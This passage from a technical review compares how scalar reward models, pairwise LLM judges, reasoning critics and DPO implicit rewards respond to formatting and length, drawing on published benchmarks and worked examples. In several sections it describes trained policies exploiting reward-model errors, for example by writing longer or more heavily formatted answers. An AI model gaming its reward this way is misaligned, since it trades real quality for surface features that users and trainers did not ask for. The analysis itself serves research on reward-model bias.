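A scalar model scores each response without access to the other, so its preference is always a difference between two separate numbers. A pairwise model's preference can be any function g of the prompt and both responses:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(g(x, A, B))

The scalar model is the special case g(x, A, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The pairwise model's extra freedom comes from attention, which lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes later ones. If one answer gives the boiling point of ethanol as 78 °C and the other as 87 °C, a pairwise model can detect the disagreement while processing the second answer, which makes an error in a long response easier to find. But it can detect just as easily that only one answer has headings and bold text, and in a minimal pair the formatting is the only difference.

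A judge that reads both answers together can also let formatting count only when their content is close in quality. In an invented example, there are three answers: A is plain with a quality of 3, B has some formatting and a quality of 2, and C has heavy formatting and a quality of 1. The judge chooses the better answer if the qualities differ by at least 2, and otherwise the more formatted one. It therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No scalar model can reproduce this cycle. On minimal pairs, the judge would choose the more formatted answer 100% of the time, yet it would never choose an answer that was at least 2 points worse. A policy optimised against it in small steps could still move from A to B to C.

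Real judges do have circular preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were most often circular when the three chatbots were similar in strength, as one would expect if some minor feature decides close cases. The study didn't test whether formatting was such a feature.

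The order of the responses matters too. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order reversed at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. One can separate this effect from the effect of formatting by splitting g into two parts:

g(x, A, B) = d(x, A, B) + c(x, A, B)

Here d changes sign when the responses swap places, while c, the position effect, stays the same. The invented pairwise model in the first section chose the formatted answer 70% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came second. In log-odds these are 0.85 and 0.41, so formatting contributes d = 0.63 and position contributes c = 0.22. Averaging over both orders cancels c but leaves d unchanged. Training for consistency has the same limit. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a pairwise critic only if it chose correctly in both orders, which discourages position bias but not a consistent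 preference for bold text.

### Pairwise against single-response scoring

Researchers can isolate the effect of reading two responses together by having the same language model judge responses both in pairs and one at a time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) did this with four open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model chose between two responses, with a tie allowed, and separately scored each response from 1 to 7. The pairs came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. After the judge had chosen a response, another model rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic without changing its facts.

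The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by single scores. The rates were nearly the same for all three kinds of rewriting, and larger judges were not consistently more resistant. None of the three is a formatting change, and even the prolix versions differed mainly in using dense, technical language.

Part of the gap may come from coarse scores. On a second set of pairs, built to be equal in quality, the single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while the pairwise judges called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. If a judge favours assertive wording by 0.3 points but gives whole-number scores, most scores won't change, though the same small preference can decide every close comparison. Similarly, in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points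 out of 10, neither significant, but still picked winners when they compared the responses directly. On questions where the scores were almost equal, repeating the comparison often changed the winner.

Coarse scores can't fully explain these results. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one response followed all its instructions and the other broke one, two or three. When they made the faulty response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions. Accuracy with single scores barely changed, and a judge could be right on these pairs only by scoring the two responses differently.

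Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the kind of pair. For ordinary pairs, they used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench. For misleading pairs, they used 319 from LLMBar in which the worse response looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked. The table gives the percentage agreement with the human labels.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, pairwise | Misleading pairs, single scores | Misleading pairs, pairwise |
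|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Ties don't explain the advantage of single scores on the misleading pairs, because Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability, which gives fine-grained results. On ordinary pairs the single scores were whole numbers, so ties may explain some of their poor results. The advantage on misleading pairs shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, and may be smaller still for current models.

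These experiments compare two ways of using a prompted language model, so they don't show that a trained scalar reward model, whose fine-grained scores seldom tie, is less biased than a pairwise one.

### Kinds of generative critic

A critic, whether a prompted general model or one fine-tuned for judging, may answer at once or reason first, and may read one response or two. Whitehouse and colleagues, for instance, also trained a critic that reads one response, reasons about it and gives a score. It learned from ordinary preference pairs, scoring each response separately and earning a reward when the preferred one scored higher.

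GRAM, from Wang, Gan and colleagues, only predicts a verdict token and writes no critique. To score a single response y, it generates a reference response and compares the two in both orders:

r(x, y) = ½ × [ p(A | y comes first) + p(B | y comes second) ]

Because the score is relative to the reference, a bulleted answer might gain less if the reference also has bullets. When Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative model on the same preference data, the scalar model was more accurate on new examples from the same source, but the generative model was more accurate on a different benchmark. They attribute this to overfitting in the scalar model. Overfitting could also affect format bias, but they didn't test whether it does.

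GRAM's loss does limit how strongly a format can count. Its training uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With Z for the gap between the model's outputs for the two verdicts and ε for the degree of uncertainty, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(Z) + ε × Z

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second penalises large gaps. In the simple model of training from the section on data, the weight on formatting grew without limit if the formatted response won every matched pair. Here it stops growing when the gap Z satisfies σ(Z) = 1 − ε. With GRAM's ε of 0.1, the gap stops at log 9, or about 2.2, so the model would still choose the formatted version every time.

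### How a critique could weaken a format effect, or justify one

RM-R1, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), is a family of critics that reason before giving a verdict. The critic first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task such as mathematics, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, justifies the weights, and compares the responses on each criterion, quoting or summarising them.

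This could weaken a format effect because the critic's notes are about content. Once it has written that one response lists a wrong symptom, the verdict can draw on that sentence, which reads the same whether the symptom was in bold or not. But the original responses are still part of the input. The probability of a verdict is a sum over all the critiques the model might write:

P(verdict | x, A, B) = Σ P(critique | x, A, B) × P(verdict | critique, x, A, B)

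Formatting can affect either factor, by changing what the critique says or by changing the verdict that follows from a given critique.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which layout affected the critique. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and one answer was a bare list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. A critic trained without examples of good reasoning described the list as clear and organised, and chose it. The full RM-R1 critic gave accuracy a weight of 40%, flagged the doubtful symptoms and chose the other answer. This is one case, chosen to illustrate the method, and both answers contained numbered lists.

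Formatting can still raise the score under the better rubric, which gave comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. If formatting raises the clarity grade by 2 points out of 10 and the comprehensiveness grade by 1, the total rises by 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. An error that costs 2 points on accuracy lowers the total by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, just enough to outweigh the formatting, but one that costs 1.5 points lowers it by only 0.6. As with the heads of a multi-head model, splitting the judgment into criteria helps only if formatting doesn't affect the separate grades.

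Jeong and colleagues found many cases where the critique was sound but the verdict wasn't. They asked judges to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both responses first, then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it went on to choose. Explaining first lowered accuracy on the misleading pairs for four of six judges. GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 68.0% to 63.0%. (The paper gives two different baselines for Llama-3.1-8B, and with the higher one its accuracy fell as well.)

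A remedy called PREPAIR has the judge critique each response without seeing the other, then compare the two using both critiques. This raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. When the two weaker judges wrote critiques in the same layout while seeing both responses, they gained less than 2 points, so the benefit came from the separation rather than the extra writing. On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR made little difference or lowered accuracy by up to 3 points.

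### Do reasoning models and general-purpose models resist bias better?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from JudgeBiasBench that, among critics, general-purpose models resist bias better than specialised judges, strong reasoning helps, and current fine-tuning may teach judges to rely on superficial features. The averages for formatting bias are consistent with these conclusions. The three models they single out for reasoning (Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) have an average bias sensitivity rate of 18%, compared with 29% for the other four prompted models, and the fine-tuned judges do worse still.

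However, the comparison between reasoning and other models is badly confounded. Of the four other prompted models, GPT-3.5-Turbo is much older and two have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fourth, Kimi-K2-Instruct, is large and recent, and Zhou and colleagues don't count it as a reasoning model. Its rate for formatting is the lowest of all 18 judges, at 12.2%, and its overall rate of 12.4% is almost the same as o4-mini's and DeepSeek-R1's. Size and general ability, rather than reasoning, could explain these results.

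The claim about fine-tuning has a similar problem, because three of the four fine-tuned judges date from 2023 or 2024 and use older base models. Only the fourth, Selene-1-Mini, allows a close comparison. It is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and it was less biased than the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least across all the biases together (23.9% against 31.6%).

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B either on bare verdicts or on verdicts with reasoning written by a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning to resist biases. The final rate was 14.3% with bare verdicts and 10.8%, 12.1% or 14.1% with reasoning, depending on which model wrote it. At a fixed size, reasoning examples lowered the rate by 0.2 to 3.5 points. Adding bias-targeted examples to the training data had a much larger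 effect, cutting the rate from 20.7% to 10.8%.

### Reasoning reward models on RM-Bench

RM-Bench separates the influence of style from general accuracy better than these pooled rates do. Chen and colleagues report results for many kinds of model, and this table shows a selection.

| Model | Kind | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus Hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
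| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | critic, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 73.7 | 56.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | critic, prompted | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 24.7 |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | critic, prompted | 74.7 | 67.8 | 54.1 | 20.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | critic, reasoning | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 19.5 |
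| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | critic, reasoning | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | critic, reasoning | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 7.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | critic, reasoning | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 |

The most informative comparison is between RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. They are similar in size and have almost the same average accuracy (70.2% and 70.1%). Much of RM-R1's training data is a cleaned part of the collection used to train the Skywork reward models. Yet RM-R1, which writes a critique first, has a gap between Easy and Hard less than half as large. It is less accurate than Skywork when style favours the correct answer and more accurate when style favours the wrong one, as one would expect if style affected its judgements less.

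Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two models have different base models and RM-R1 was also trained on mathematics and code pairs and on reasoning written by stronger models. Chen and colleagues had also dropped about 30% of the Skywork collection because a stray marker appeared only in the rejected responses. The Gemma-based Skywork model, a scalar model that does no reasoning, has a gap of 23.1 points, close to the critic's 19.5.

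The smallest gap in the table, 7.8 points, also leaves it unclear how much reasoning reduces the influence of style in chat. The critic with that gap gets 83.9% of the mathematics comparisons right, against 60.6% for the Skywork 8B model, but only 64.0% of the chat comparisons, against Skywork's 69.5%. A critic that can solve a problem has little need to rely on style, but chat answers often can't be checked this way. Chen and colleagues don't separate Easy from Hard within each domain, so the gap for chat alone can't be calculated.

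Two comparisons hold the base model fixed, but both report only RM-Bench averages. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32B model on the same data with and without reasoning, and it averaged 79.1% with reasoning and 75.4% without. Whitehouse and colleagues report 69.5% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 80.8% for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Either improvement could come from better mathematics rather than less attention to style.

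*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives Easy and Hard scores for scalar models and reasoning critics trained on the same preference data, though from different base models.

| Training data | Scalar: Easy / Hard (%) | Scalar gap (points) | Critic: Easy / Hard (%) | Critic gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 / 71.1 | 21.0 | 90.5 / 72.1 | 18.4 |
| Multilingual | 86.5 / 80.0 | 6.5 | 90.7 / 75.1 | 15.6 |
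| English and multilingual | 89.4 / 71.9 | 17.5 | 91.2 / 71.2 | 20.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (an earlier dataset) | 91.0 / 64.5 | 26.5 | 90.7 / 69.9 | 20.8 |

The average gap is about the same for both designs, 18.7 points for critics and 17.9 for scalar models, and critics have the smaller gap on two of the four datasets. The published figures may understate the critics' advantage, because the scalar scores match an average over all pairs, while the critics' scores match an average that weights the four domains equally. Equal weighting would lower the scalar models' overall accuracy by about 2 to 3 points and could widen their gaps.

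The scalar models can still be compared with one another, and changing only the training data moved their gap from 6.5 to 26.5 points. A scalar model trained only on the code portion had a gap of 41.8 points, perhaps because the annotators' instructions for code covered comments and coding style. The critics' gaps varied much less.

Sampling more critiques doesn't remove the bias. Averaging 32 critiques raised the critics' Easy and Hard scores by about a point each on the three HelpSteer3 datasets, so the gap stayed about the same. Averaging cancels random differences between critiques but not a preference they share. It also takes a lot of computation, since even one critique can take more than 100 times as much as a scalar score. A critique isn't necessary for a high Hard score either, since the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M scores at least about 88%, higher than every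 critic in these tables.

### Telling a judge to ignore style

The simplest remedy would be an instruction in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues told judges to assess only whether a response followed its instructions, and not to let length influence them. When two responses were equally good, the pairwise judges still tended to favour the wordier one. The instruction may have reduced the bias, but the judges weren't also tested without it, and it mentioned only length, not formatting. A proper test would give one judge the same minimal pairs with and without an instruction to ignore formatting. It would also include prompts where the user had asked for a list, to check that the judge doesn't start penalising formatting the user requested.

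More detailed guidance had small effects in related tests. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist slightly reduced circular preferences, while asking judges to reason first made them less sensitive to the order of the responses but made circular preferences more common. Chen and colleagues found that adding a rubric to the prompt during training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.1%, though that benchmark doesn't isolate formatting.

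Fine-tuning alone on examples of how to reason about bias also did little to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100 such examples for each type of bias, and its overall bias sensitivity rate fell only from 26.9% to 26.4%. Reinforcement learning on biased pairs, without those examples, lowered the rate to 12.7%.

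## Do the implicit rewards of direct preference optimisation share the bias?

Implicit rewards can share the bias, and in their formula each formatting mark contributes separately to the score. Whether a mark raises or lowers the score depends largely on the training data. In experiments that use the same training data for both, implicit rewards usually perform worse on new wording than scalar reward models do. These experiments didn't measure whether implicit rewards also favour formatting more.

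### A sum over tokens

The implicit reward, as the first section explained, is β times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

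r(x, y) = Σₜ β × [ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ]

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, scores DPO models with this sum, without the constant β. Each asterisk, bullet and line break adds its own term to the sum.

The list of five countries from the first section, with each name in bold, contains ten bold markers if the model treats each pair of asterisks as one token. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of each marker by 0.3, making it about 1.35 times as probable as before, the markers add 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 to the reward. If the bold and plain versions were otherwise equal, this would turn an even choice into a 57% preference for the bold one. With fifty markers, the preference would be 82%. A scalar reward model computes its score from a single hidden state instead of summing over tokens, and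 the fiftieth marker may change that state very little.

Adding asterisks also changes the log-ratios of the country names, because each word's probability depends on the tokens before it. If each name's log-ratio fell by 0.6, the five names' contribution to the reward would fall by 5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the preference for bold would disappear.

### Length enters by the same route

The implicit reward of a longer response sums more per-token log-ratios. If the average log-ratio is 0.02 per token and β is 0.1, a response of 300 tokens scores 0.6 and one of 200 tokens scores 0.4, even if they are equally good. If the average is negative, the longer response scores lower.

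Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) published the first study of length exploitation in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on human preferences between chatbot answers and between summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were only slightly longer on average than the others (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for chatbot answers, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries), but the trained policies wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. Policies trained with a smaller β, which lets them drift further from the reference model, wrote the longest responses.

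Park and colleagues then used the implicit reward to score the responses in the dataset and the policy's own responses. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own. They conclude that the policy exploits the reward's errors outside the training data, as happens with ordinary reward models.

Part of this result follows from the formula itself. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are then 0.47 and −0.92. Their average is −0.22 on text from the reference model, which uses both tokens equally often, and +0.19 on text from the trained policy, which uses the first token 80% of the time. In general, the average log-ratio can't be positive on the reference model's own text or negative on the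 policy's. Any policy that has moved away from its reference will therefore tend to give its own longer responses higher implicit rewards, whether or not it has learned a preference for length.

#### The length term and what followed

To correct the problem, Park and colleagues subtracted α points per token from the reward that the policy tries to raise. With Δ for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the DPO loss becomes:

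loss = −log σ( Δ + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

The extra term attributes part of a longer response's win to its length. If α is 0.01 and Δ is 0, the factor that scales the pair's gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.38 when the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.62 when it is 50 tokens shorter. Policies trained this way wrote responses much closer in length to those of the starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge, their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue, and 15% higher on summaries, than ordinary DPO policies achieved with equally long responses.

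Later work attributes part of the bias to DPO itself. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that summing rewards over tokens overestimates the reward gap when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter, so that longer chosen responses contribute more to training. This last step is uncertain, because a longer response contributes more tokens to the gradient, but a larger reward gap reduces the factor that scales the gradient. The paper's remedy, SamPO, computes the reward gap from equal numbers of tokens, sampled at random from each response. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and reports that its correction shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

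### Length and Markdown with real annotators

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested these corrections and measured reliance on Markdown as well as length. They used MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. The annotators preferred the longer response about 73% of the time, and preferred a response with Markdown to a plain one about as often. The researchers trained a 0.5B and an 8B language model with several versions of DPO, three times each, and checked how often the implicit reward matched the annotators' preferences on new pairs.

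Their measure is the reward's accuracy on pairs that differ in the feature minus its accuracy on pairs that don't. A reward that uses Markdown as a cue should predict the labels better when only one response has Markdown, so its gap should be positive. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. The version in the last column adds to the loss a parameter for the annotators' shared preference for the feature.

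| Feature and model size | Ordinary DPO | SamPO | Length term | Annotator-bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 0.5B | 12.6 | 8.8 | −4.0 | 1.9 |
| Length, 8B | 9.5 | 6.1 | −3.8 | 3.4 |
| Markdown, 0.5B | 6.6 | 5.3 | −3.9 | 0.4 |
| Markdown, 8B | 6.7 | 4.0 | −3.1 | 3.3 |

With ordinary DPO, all four gaps are positive and larger than their margins of error, so the implicit reward seems to pick up a preference for Markdown from the labels. These gaps aren't proof by themselves, because pairs that differ in Markdown may also differ in length, or differ more in quality and so be easier to judge.

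The other columns help separate the effect of the design from that of the data. If the sum over tokens were the main cause of DPO's length bias, comparing equal numbers of tokens should remove most of it. SamPO, which makes this comparison, lowered the length gap by only about a third, and the smaller model's answers were 36 tokens longer than with ordinary DPO. The annotator-bias term nearly closed both the length and Markdown gaps in the smaller model, even though it leaves the implicit reward as a sum over tokens. This suggests that most of that model's reliance on length and Markdown came from the labels. In the 8B model, the term closed only half to two-thirds of each gap, so the design may still contribute, though the margins of error were about as large as the remaining gaps.

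The length term turned all four gaps negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as an inverted bias.

### How one training pair changes other rewards

Razin and colleagues examined the design more directly by analysing how a training step on one preference pair changes the reward of a different response. Their analysis holds the hidden states fixed, so the step changes only the linear head u in the scalar model and only the language model's final layer in the implicit reward. That final layer has a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary.

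Write x′ and y′ for the new prompt and response, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For the scalar model:

change in r(x′, y′) = η × (1 − σ(Δ)) × h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected) )

The new response's reward rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its exact tokens matter only through the hidden state, which largely reflects meaning, so its reward can rise even if it shares no words with the chosen response.

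For the implicit reward, ignoring very small terms:

change in r(x′, y′) = η × (1 − σ(Δ)) × β² × ( S(chosen) − S(rejected) )

S(y) = Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ × ( h′ₖ · hₗ )

The double sum compares every token k of the new response with every token l of the training response. The vectors h′ₖ and hₗ are the hidden states just before those tokens. The coefficient ρₖₗ depends on the tokens themselves:

ρₖₗ = m − p(new token in the training context) − p(training token in the new context) + o

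Here m is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 if not. The overlap o is the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts, summed over all tokens.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts, so the overlap is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the chosen response and the new one both have "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the new response becomes more likely. If the new response has "sure" instead, ρ is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, and it becomes less likely, although it means the same. This happens because the probabilities of the two words sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

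The equations suggest two predictions about formatting, which Razin and colleagues didn't test. First, an implicit reward should learn formatting preferences easily. Correct answers to different questions share few words, but they can share the same tokens for bold text and bullets, so what the model learns about those tokens from one response carries over to others. Second, the preference may be for the notation rather than the appearance. Markdown text looks the same whether it is made bold with asterisks or underscores. If the chosen responses always use asterisks, an implicit reward could favour asterisks and penalise underscores, while a scalar model would be more likely to treat them alike.

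### Words that never appeared in training

A theorem in the same paper gives an extreme case. It assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both designs can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as training responses. Under these conditions, the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50%, however long training lasts. After enough training, the scalar model correctly ranks at least the test pairs that the widest-margin linear separator of the training pairs would rank correctly.

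Training on "yes" against "no" changes only the rows of weights for those two tokens. The rewards of two unseen tokens, such as "certainly" and "nope", start out equal and stay equal, and a tie counts as half correct, which gives the 50%. The linear head has no separate row for each token, so what it learns from "yes" can apply to "certainly" if their hidden states are similar.

Real responses are long, and training normally changes the hidden states too, so Razin and colleagues ran an experiment without restricting either. They took statements from a personality dataset and wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained scalar and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both designs ranked the original responses perfectly, for the training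 statements and for new ones. When the researchers reworded the responses, the scalar models still ranked them correctly every time, while the implicit rewards did so only about 2% of the time.

The 2% figure is far below the 50% in the theorem, so the implicit rewards were systematically higher for the wrong answer. The wording may explain why. The reworded agreeing responses begin "My response would be", and two of the four original rejected responses also begin with "My". Training had made that opening less probable, which would lower the reward of any response that starts with it. The reworded disagreeing responses begin "I lean toward", and none of the original responses starts with "I". The experiment is good evidence that implicit rewards can depend on particular tokens, but different rewordings might have given a much higher figure.

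### The same data, two designs

The table shows accuracy (%) on each test set for the larger experiment introduced earlier. It also includes a second round, in which Razin and colleagues trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | new UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | the same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
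| UltraFeedback | the same pairs in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | the same pairs in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | new RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

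The mathematics result after training on RewardMATH supports the theory most clearly. Both designs were almost perfect on new problems from the same source, but the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to chance on mathematics written in a different style.

The chat results are less clear. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both designs by 6 to 7 points, which removed about a quarter of the scalar models' advantage over guessing and nearly half of the implicit rewards'. Translation changes almost every word, yet it lowered the implicit rewards' accuracy by only about 3 points, compared with 9 to 11 for the scalar models. One possible reason is that a translation usually keeps the line breaks, the list markers and the relative lengths of the two responses. An implicit reward that relied on those features would lose little accuracy, but nobody has checked whether these rewards relied on them.

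Razin and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations for the difference between the designs, including the idea that an implicit reward must learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. They trained both designs to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit rewards identified the valid routes in 99.3% of new pairs, but the same models couldn't write any valid routes.

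An earlier comparison found a smaller difference. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both designs from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two designs did about equally well, with the scalar model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the scalar model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, though the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

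Razin and colleagues' training setup may explain why they found a 10.6-point difference even on new pairs from the same dataset. They trained for five passes over only 2,000 pairs, until both designs ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues trained the scalar models for one pass and DPO for two. If implicit rewards memorise exact wording more readily than scalar models do, more passes over fewer pairs would reduce their accuracy more.

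On RM-Bench, the Tulu 2.5 DPO models had higher average accuracy than scalar models trained on the same four datasets, which seems to contradict both studies. But half of the RM-Bench average comes from mathematics and code, where implicit rewards often did better in Razin and colleagues' study too. The averages also don't measure how much formatting influenced either design.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also scored the DPO models without the reference model, using log π(y | x) alone. Average accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points and was lower than that of the scalar models on every dataset. Each token adds a negative term to log π(y | x), so longer responses tend to score lower whether or not they are correct. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of this penalty. The choice of reference model therefore affects how an implicit reward responds to length, and probably to formatting.

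A newer result favours scalar models but doesn't control for training data. On *RMGAP*, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.4%, compared with 70.0% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

### Why did Zephyr avoid bold text?

An implicit reward can depend heavily on particular tokens without favouring them. If the log-ratio in the first example were −0.3 per marker instead of +0.3, the ten markers would subtract 0.3 from the reward, and the preference for the bold version would be 43%. This is consistent with the tests of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, in which Zephyr had the weakest preference for bold of any model. Zephyr was still sensitive to other surface features, and rejected responses with emojis or affirmative openings in most pairs. On RM-Bench, some other DPO models favour styled responses and others favour plainer ones.

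Zephyr's training data also contained little information about whether bold was preferred. Of the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback, about 1,900 chosen responses and 1,600 rejected ones contain it. If no pair had bold in both responses, the bold response would have been chosen only 55% of the time. With such a weak signal, side effects of training on other tokens could easily determine whether the implicit reward favours or penalises bold.

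Another possible reason is that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The test responses came from seven other language models, and Zephyr's average log-ratio on their text may have been negative, in which case added tokens would tend to lower the score. This fits Zephyr's bias against bold, emojis and affirmative openings, which all add tokens, and its bias towards exclamation marks, which can replace full stops one for one. It doesn't explain the 58% win rate for links, which also add tokens.

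It is also unclear which reference model the test used. The paper describes the reference as Zephyr's base model but gives Zephyr's own name for it, and using Zephyr as its own reference would have made every reward zero. If the reference was the original Mistral 7B, rather than the fine-tuned version from which DPO training began, the win rates also include the effect of whatever Zephyr learned about formatting from its supervised examples.

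## When is a preference for formatting an error?

Researchers judge a reward model's preference for formatting by three standards: indifference, human preference and correctness. In minimal pairs, Zephyr chose the bold version 37.5% of the time and FsfairX chose it 95.5% of the time. Both are biased if bold text should make no difference, but FsfairX may be closer to right if a reward model should reflect what readers like and readers like bold text.

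The standards differ in what they require of the simple model used earlier for RM-Bench, in which a reward model adds *a* points for a correct answer and *b* points for the richer style. The indifference standard requires *b* to be zero. The human-preference standard requires *b* to equal the value people place on the style, which may vary from prompt to prompt and may be negative. The correctness standard only requires *b* to be smaller in size than *a*, so that style never outweighs correctness.

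### A recipe, a condolence note and a wrong answer

The table shows which version should score higher under each standard. The human-preference column assumes ordinary tastes.

| The two versions | Indifference | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe as numbered steps, or the same steps in one paragraph | tie | numbered steps | no requirement |
| A condolence note in prose, or the same sentences under headings and bullets | tie | prose | no requirement |
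| A wrong answer in neat bullets, or a correct plain answer | correct answer | whichever people choose | correct answer |

Zhang and colleagues apply the indifference standard when they expect an unbiased model to have a win rate near 50% on identical content. The best argument for this standard is that even a small *b* can change a policy a great deal during training, because the policy can add bullets much more easily than it can improve its content, and in online training the reward model keeps scoring the policy's newest responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that this holds even if people really do prefer the format. They also point out that a small group of annotators stands in for all future users, who may have other tastes.

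The condolence note is a hard case for the view that a reward model should be indifferent to formatting, because giving the versions with and without headings the same score does not train the policy to leave the headings out. A defender of this view could reply that a request for condolences implies prose, which makes the layout part of the task. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' definition of bias, which covers only attributes irrelevant to the task. But someone then has to decide which layout suits which request, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking people.

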